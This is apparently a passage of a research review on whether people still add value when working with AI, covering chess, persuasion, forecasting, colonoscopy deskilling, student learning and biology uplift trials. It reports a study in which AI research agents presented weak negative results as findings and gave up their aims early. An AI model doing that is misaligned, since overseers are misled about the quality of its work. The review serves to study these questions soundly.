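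In *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), Cowen thought the partnership was over for the time being. He thought it might return once there were several engines as strong as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program. A person could then look for positions where the engines disagreed and question them further. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), he reported that a program was choosing between the engines.

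Nobody can date the end of the centaurs' advantage exactly. A clean test would give both sides the same engine and hardware and let a person intervene on only one side, but freestyle entrants used whatever they had. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the essayist Gwern Branwen put the end somewhere between 2011 and 2020. He calls the last stage, in which no person can improve the machine's results, "ultrahuman". If he is right, the centaurs' advantage lasted 13 to 22 years after León.

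The international federation for correspondence chess allows engines. Players have days for each move, so this should be where a person can add the most to an engine's play. Jon Edwards (2023), who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* how he used to beat opponents who had engines as good as his. In one game, the engines of the time rated highest a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn ending. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a won ending, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a move that at first appeared to lose a piece.

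Then engines began to use neural networks, and such chances nearly disappeared. Edwards won his title with two more wins than losses, compared with 12 more for an earlier champion, Hans Berliner, and one of Edwards's wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a poster on the US Chess forum noticed that only the last-placed player in Edwards's final won or lost more than two games, and that some of that player's lost games had stopped in level positions.

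All these draws show that people rarely change the result any more, though they may still improve some moves. Most experts believe chess is a draw with correct play, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes the first world champion saying so in the 1880s. Suppose an engine makes a losing mistake in 10% of games and its human partner catches half of them, saving five games in every hundred. If a better engine makes such a mistake in only 1% of games, an equally skilful partner saves just one game in 200, or about one game in every twelve tournaments of 16 games, because there are fewer mistakes to catch.

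### What carries over from chess

In a comment shared on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), Gwern also predicted that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. A reader replied that one can't generalise so easily from games with limited options and full information. Chess also has fixed rules and undisputed results, so an engine can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Hospitals can't quickly practise on millions of patients, and doctors may disagree about what counts as a good result.

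Other parts of the story don't depend on the rules of chess. Engines kept improving after they passed the best human, while their human partners stayed much the same. As calculated earlier, a reviewer of fixed skill quickly becomes a liability. People also moved from choosing moves to the higher-level job of choosing between engines, then lost that job too. Even experts were slow to notice. In 2017, Kasparov still said that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best machines.

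The continued popularity of chess is the part of its history with AI least likely to be repeated in other fields, though people who are optimistic about jobs sometimes cite it. Fans pay to watch people play chess, but hardly anyone would pay extra for a human to read their medical scan if a machine read it better.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't clearly beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their prediction covers only this kind of persuasion, and it applies to people who can use simple tools.

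*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough contest so far. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts below are relative to a non-political chat.

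| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
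| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The coached debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI won largely through speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

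The human persuaders had no AI during the conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and people couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers concede that this may have slowed the human persuaders. Even a simple tool, such as a file of prepared paragraphs, might have closed part of the gap. Nobody tested whether debaters would improve or worsen an AI's drafts by editing them.

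Agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's own interests either. The last experiment came closer, because people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but nobody could lose more than £1. By September 2026, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who responded again. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

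The prediction about persuasion still holds, but mainly because it is so narrow. A broader prediction, that trained people could match AI in an ordinary text argument, would have been wrong.

### Forecasting

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that people still forecast better than AI, and projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

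The human entrants in this Cup had better tools than the debaters did. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, although it isn't clear how many entrants did so. The writer works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters, yet he says such results are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions. Entrants to an open contest are not an organised team of the best forecasters, and the winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has usually had some luck.

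A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute is probably better evidence. The institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a changing set of questions. That result is still consistent with a prediction that AI won't pull ahead. If people are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, AI should catch up with them and then stop gaining. If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, AI will beat people by growing margins. The next few seasons should start to show which is happening.

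AI could pull ahead of people by doing research that they would skip. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future, whose writer used to think that human judgement would keep people ahead, now suggests that forecasters may often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take them too long.

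People may keep an advantage on harder kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters. Governments ask conditional questions when they choose policies, so skill at answering them may matter more than results in the Cup.

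People also built the winning systems, choosing the data, combining models from several companies and testing new instructions on past events. This resembles freestyle chess, where the human contribution moved away from individual decisions before it shrank. The most spectacular result in the news coverage came from a person working with AI, one of Preseen's founders, who turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A return like that takes luck and big risks as well as good forecasts, and reporters are less likely to write about people who lost their money. The co-founder of FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that a leading human forecaster it employs knows "he's not secure in his job".

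### Research and programming

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The rise is too steep to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings, but it doesn't measure how good the research would be without the supervisors.

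In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the supervisors. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

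The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed much the same ideas as the human researchers, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent.

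Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The result also suits the view of Kapoor and Narayanan, who are among the paper's many authors. But a rerun of one question with a different company's model and software failed in nearly all the same ways, and the scores weren't borderline. The finding applies to models from mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer ones.

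Both results can be true, because leading a supervised piece of work is easier than taking an open question to a publishable answer. People still seem to be needed to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an approach. In Prospect, a professor describes a student who used AI to finish a semester's work over a weekend. The two of them spent hours trying to interpret the impressive graphs before they looked at the raw data and discovered that the AI had produced garbage.

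Narayanan expects this pattern to last. In the keynote published in AI as Normal Technology, he compares AI researchers to a rowing crew whose boat has acquired an engine, so that their job becomes steering. He thinks evaluating AI systems is very hard to automate. Chess is a reason for caution, because choosing between chess engines was also a kind of steering, and a program could learn to do it from the results of games. Research has no equally quick and reliable score. If AI developers find a good substitute, Narayanan's argument will be much weaker.

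### Use and employment

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations in the first report, in February 2025, then 47% that August and 52% in November. The share did not decline steadily, but these figures cover less than a year and stop before the models of 2026. "Augmentation" also describes only a style of conversation, and the Index doesn't measure whether people did better work as a result.

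Employment figures are reassuring for some professions, but they don't measure changes in pay or in the work itself. Narayanan says that the number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted, about a decade ago, that they would be practically extinct in five years. He adds that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. He attributes this to people wanting more of a service when it gets cheaper. But a translator who now corrects machine drafts for less money still counts as employed.

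Narayanan also mentions that cash machines led banks to open more branches and hire more tellers. But the number of American tellers fell sharply after about 2010, as customers began to bank on their phones. A technology can support a job for decades before a later version makes that job unnecessary.

Young workers may be seeing the first losses. In an August 2026 update to their study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement. Employers may be giving AI the simple tasks that beginners used to do, though weak hiring in the technology industry could explain part of the gap.

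### A test that would settle it

None of this evidence compares AI alone with people using the same AI, on the same work, across successive generations of models. That comparison would settle the question for a given kind of work. In forecasting, for example, the winning system could compete alone against a strong team using the same system. The system competing alone should get extra computing power worth as much as the team's wages, since an employer could spend the money on either.

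Suppose the system alone has an average squared error of 0.16 in the first year and the team using it has 0.15. If the next system scores 0.14 alone and the team using it does too, the human contribution has disappeared, as it did in chess. If the team scores 0.13, the humans still add something after one improvement in the machine. To count as lasting, their contribution would have to continue through several more improvements, on conditional questions as well as ordinary ones. Persuasion researchers could run the same test by letting debaters edit an AI's messages, and Kirgis and colleagues could do so by giving some of their agents a human supervisor for an hour a day.

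## Does using AI strengthen or weaken its users?

How long people continue to add something to AI depends partly on how using it affects them. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, judged a tool by what its users can do without it. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), he called the abacus "complementary" because expert users can put it aside and work with an imaginary one. He called a calculator "competitive" because it makes its users quicker, but without it they are no better at arithmetic than before. He also classed satellite navigation and machine learning as competitive.

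The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the technology ethics institute IEET, objected that some good tools fit neither description. He thinks much better with a pen and notepad than without them. He can't replace them with imaginary ones, but they don't do his thinking for him. So a tool isn't necessarily flawed because people need to keep it.

Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, classifies people's relations with tools, rather than the tools themselves, as enhancement (beneficial), replacement (neutral) or displacement (harmful). In a preprint of the paper, Guest (2025) explains that a calculator harms a child who hasn't yet learned to add, but does little to an adult who has. She concedes that the adult's long division may atrophy, but says we tolerate that. She counts writing essays with a language model as displacement, and says that people who merely prompt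 a chatbot damage their chance of learning anything substantial.

The obvious experiment to test whether she is right is to measure people again without the tool. For learners, the experiment also needs a comparison group. Suppose a trainee finds 60% of fractures alone, 80% with AI and, after a year of using AI, 65% alone. The trainee has improved by five points, but if similar trainees who never used AI now find 75%, using AI has left the trainee ten points below where they would otherwise be.

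### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors have run the most direct tests. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

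Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with those from three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

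With the software on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, which was better than they were now doing without it but no better than before it arrived. A hospital that compared only its current results with and without the software would have credited it with a gain of three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials of these systems have overstated the benefit in the same way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials with detection rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, but thinks the suspicion is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each comparison group had already been using AI.

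The main weakness of the Polish study is that the patients changed too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients in the unaided group were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences. The records also lacked the time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers important. Doctors may have hurried because they had nearly twice as many procedures to do.

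Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, they had come to rely on it but still knew how to find adenomas, and their performance might recover once it was permanently removed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) tested this in Norway by taking the software away. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp (any growth, adenoma or not) of five millimetres or more.

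| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept about half of their gain, but this almost disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, who had all started with below-average rates, did 25 or fewer after the software was removed, so the doctors with higher rates counted for more in the later average. The software was therefore like Krakauer's calculator, in that it helped them while it was on but left little lasting benefit. They may even have lost some skill, because by the last phase they had been in the study about 17 months longer on average. That extra experience might have raised their rates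 anyway, and there was no group of trainees who had spent the same time without AI to compare them with.

For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. So the Norwegian trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, but not against a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but wears off. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall while AI was in use. That is harder to reconcile with the Polish result, although the doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons.

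*Augmentation or erosion* found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI apart from the Polish study. The largest new study, Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), covered more than 334,000 American colonoscopies and found that AI raised detection among endoscopists of every skill level. It doesn't show how well the same doctors would now detect adenomas without AI.

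### Practising with a chatbot

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils practised mathematics with either their notes and textbooks alone, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or a version of it set up as a tutor. They then took an exam without any of these.

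Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Many had simply asked it for the answer. The tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without revealing the answer. Pupils who used it scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam.

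Guest cites an earlier version of this experiment as evidence that chatbots harm learning. The tutor's results are evidence that the harm depends on how a chatbot responds, which fits her principle of judging the relation between person and device rather than the device itself. But the tutor only avoided the harm, since its pupils scored far higher in practice and showed no measurable improvement in mathematics. A school that judged either chatbot by its pupils' homework would therefore greatly overestimate how much they had learned. Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot also misjudged their learning, as they didn't think they had learned less.

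Adults can make the same mistake. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin, working with Anthropic, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library they didn't know. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had not made its users significantly faster at the tasks. Programmers who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may already have been keener to learn.

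A well-designed AI tutor can also help students learn more. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 Harvard physics students took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. They learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. They were tested straight after each lesson, so the study did not measure how much they remembered by the end of the year.

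### What Go players learned

The best evidence of experts improving with AI comes from Go, a board game long considered too subtle for computers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, and within a few years players could study at home with programs just as strong. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a modern program to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

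Professional players' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past. Professionals compete without computers, so their games test how well they play without AI.

Some of this improvement must be memorised openings, which a player can repeat without understanding them. The program that judged the moves also evaluates positions much like the programs the players had studied, so it may overrate moves that imitate those programs. There is also no comparison group of professionals who never had AI. Even so, the improvement came after decades of full-time study by the world's best players, and copying alone doesn't easily explain better original moves.

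A Go player commits to a move before seeing the program's alternative, works out why the alternative is better, and then has to play without the program in the next tournament. A Polish endoscopist sees the AI's mark on the screen while still looking. Nobody has randomly assigned experts to these two ways of working for long enough to test whether this difference explains the results, but the results from the Turkish pupils fit this explanation, because the chatbot that withheld the answer did less damage.

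### When people and AI learn from each other

So far, this section has covered cases where the AI stayed the same while its users changed. But developers also train AI on what people do, so an AI can learn an error from people and pass it back to them.

Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced an error from people to an AI program and back to people. Participants briefly saw 12 faces and judged whether they looked more happy or more sad on average. They said "sad" 53% of the time, although the right answer was "sad" half the time. A program trained on their judgements labelled the faces "sad" 65% of the time. New participants started with almost no bias, but after seeing the program's answers, they said "sad" about 56% of the time.

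A program can exaggerate a bias without any fault in its design. Suppose the faces were so ambiguous that the program could learn nothing from them. It would match human answers most often by always saying "sad", which would turn a bias of 53% into one of 100%. The real program did learn something from the faces, so it exaggerated the bias less.

People who exchanged judgements with other people did not become more biased in this way. Participants also underestimated how much the AI had influenced them. In another task, an accurate program made people more accurate, so the loop can spread good judgement as well as bad. The experiment covered only one cycle of the loop, so it does not show that the bias keeps growing with each cycle.

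*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi et al., 2025) describes a continuous loop outside the laboratory, in which people's choices become the data that train recommendation systems, and the systems' suggestions then shape people's next choices. For example, a woman watches two cookery videos, the site offers her ten more, and she watches some because the site offered them. Her viewing record is now better evidence that she likes cookery, but the site's developers can't tell from it whether she already liked cookery or the recommendations created the taste. This is a better example of co-evolution, in the loose sense, than the radiologists and their AI program, because a recommendation system changes in response to its users every time its developers retrain it.

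AI can also affect people who don't use it. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI now takes part in all three processes by which culture evolves: it produces new ideas, passes ideas on, and helps select which ones people see. A child who learns Go from a human teacher today may learn openings that a program invented. Testing the child without AI would not detect this influence, because it came through the teacher.

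Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) ask in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* where such a loop might lead over decades. They divide human ability into fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill). In their equations, how fast each changes depends on its own level and the other's, and AI's capability alters the strength of these influences, for better or worse.

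If people who hand their reasoning to AI learn less from solving problems, their fluid intelligence contributes less to their knowledge. Under some conditions in the model, ability stays near a stable level until this contribution falls below a threshold, and then the stable level no longer exists. Ability would then decline suddenly, and a test taken shortly before might give little warning. Under other conditions, where accumulated knowledge starts to hinder fresh reasoning, fluid intelligence and knowledge rise and fall in a repeating cycle.

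These results come from equations rather than from observing people. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis and an open question. They cite a widely reported experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which 54 adults wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting their own essays and showed weaker connections between brain regions as they wrote. But the brain measurements were taken during the task, so they don't establish a lasting decline, and only 18 participants returned for a session in which they switched methods. Researchers would have to measure the same people's unaided reasoning for many years to test for a threshold.

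### When losing a skill does no harm

The usual reply to worries about lost skills is that people have always given up skills they no longer needed. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will make people forgetful. Danaher points out in his essay for IEET that hardly anyone now regrets the invention. Writing changed what was worth remembering and freed people to think about other things, and learning to read also changed the brain. If AI finds adenomas more reliably than doctors do, the skill of finding them unaided might fall out of use, as long division has.

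The colonoscopy figures show roughly when this reply works. Suppose a doctor's detection rate rises eight points above its original level when AI is on, as in the pooled trials, and falls six points below it when AI is off, as in Poland. If the software runs on 95% of days, the average gain is 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 6, or 7.3 points. Patients benefit on average as long as it runs on more than about 43% of days. But if the trials overstated the benefit, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, there may be no gain to offset the loss. In their data, detection with AI was three points lower than before AI was introduced.

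The calculation also assumes that the software fails under ordinary conditions. But machines often hand control back to people in an emergency, when the task is hardest, which is why Bainbridge worried about operators who only watch. Guest quotes a similar warning that cosmonauts who have spent the flight as observers are unlikely to carry out the right procedure after a failure.

People may also need an old skill to check the machine's work. A doctor who can't find adenomas alone has no good way to notice that the software is missing them. Learners may need the skill to acquire another one that AI doesn't supply. A pupil who never learns to rearrange an equation will struggle with physics even if a chatbot can rearrange it perfectly. And some activities are valuable because a particular person does them. Messages telling someone you love them, an example Danaher borrows from the philosopher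 Evan Selinger, may be worth little if an app writes them.

More broadly, Danaher worries that the reply works only if people will always have something better to do with the time they save. Readers gave up memorising long poems and took on work that writing had made possible. If AI becomes better than people at the new work too, they could lose the old skill without gaining anything in exchange.

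Where an old skill still matters, an obvious precaution is to have people practise it regularly without AI. Airlines and hospitals could easily schedule this, but it may not be enough. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, and their detection rate fell in those procedures.

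## Should capability and risk be measured on the model or on people using it?

Developers usually find out what a new AI model can do by testing it alone, for example with a chemistry exam. But a school choosing software and a government worried about poison gas both want to know what people can do with the model. They can't work that out from an exam score, even one of 90%, so they need two more measurements, one of people using the tools they already have and one of similar people using the model as well. If 10% of novices complete a practical task with the internet alone and 15% complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

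Uplift here means augmentation measured against a stated baseline, but organisations use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the definitions. A paper from the research organisation RAND defines it as any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for the help AI might give to people who intend harm. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to changes between model versions, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

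### How an uplift trial works

Researchers want participants who resemble the people they are trying to learn about, but they often take whoever they can get. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run these trials and found that most recruited through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. A trial on students is weak evidence of what a trained chemist with bad intentions could do.

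The researchers also need a baseline, which in safety research is usually the internet without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may consult a chatbot at home after the session. Researchers can block AI tools in the laboratory, but then they compare the model with a kind of internet that fewer and fewer people use.

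Researchers assign each participant at random to work with or without the model, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. They should also choose the outcome measure in advance and use the same version of the model throughout. A badly chosen measure can overstate how much the AI helps. If judges reward long, fluent answers, for example, a chatbot will raise scores without making anyone more competent.

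The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. With the factor of 8.6, the trial has a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of finding an improvement when there is none. It needs 86 people per group if AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and about 420 per group if AI raises it from 50% to 60%. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants across all groups, so a typical one can reliably detect only a large effect.

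Researchers need fewer participants if they can give each person many tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. The agent's benefit was statistically significant, but five people and 20 papers are too few to show whether the agent helps in every field or only in some.

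### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is one of the clearest comparisons of models with their users. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten situations written by doctors, such as that of a 20-year-old student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

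When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using one. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than people without a chatbot.

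Bean and colleagues could tell roughly where the knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with users, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were tested alone. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third were right. The conditions users kept were right only slightly more often.

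The participants were acting, so they knew only what their script contained, whereas a real patient could answer an unexpected question about her headache. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not show that they do. When Bean and colleagues tested the models on licensing exam questions about the same conditions, in several cases a model scored over 80% while its users scored under 20%. They also had another AI play the patient. It named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its results on the ten scenarios had no relationship to those of real people.

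A model's score can also make it look less useful than it is. For instance, the AI that was right about 73% of the bird pictures helped people reach 90%. Kulveit and colleagues cite a finding by Bansal and others that making an AI more accurate on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when a more complex model will go wrong. A buyer who picks the model with the best score may therefore not get the one that works best with people.

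Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to risk, writing that testing only the AI for its potential to help with biological weapons or misinformation would greatly underestimate the danger. They offer no measurements to support this, and the results of the largest laboratory trial so far suggest the opposite, at least for beginners.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models do very well on written biology tests, which has led to fears that they could teach beginners to make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help beginners with related laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight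 weeks in the summer of 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups first had four hours of training in using AI. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them, so the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, registered before the trial, was whether a participant finished a core sequence of three tasks.

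Four of the 77 people with AI finished the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

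Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which by the formula above requires just over 70 people in each group. At the success rate they found, detecting a doubling would have required about 350 in each group. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does not show that AI "made no difference", because it would probably have missed a substantial one.

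The smaller results mostly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. So AI seems to have helped people start and get further, though it did not clearly help them finish.

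Because each task had too few successes to show much on its own, the team later built a statistical model that combined all five. They assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related, so that evidence from one could improve the estimate for another, and they accounted for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

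If 20% of novices would succeed at some task with the internet alone, the estimated ratio of 1.42 implies that about 28% would succeed with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For completing all three core tasks, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing them all. The team chose this analysis after the main one had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

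The participants' opinions are consistent with AI having a modest benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

AI helps beginners much more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices answering difficult biology questions with and without language models, and found that those with the models were about four times as accurate. That is above the range Hong and colleagues give for a typical laboratory task, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the outcomes and models differed. The gap is probably because a chatbot can supply an answer for someone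 to type, whereas laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. Even on the computer tasks, the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

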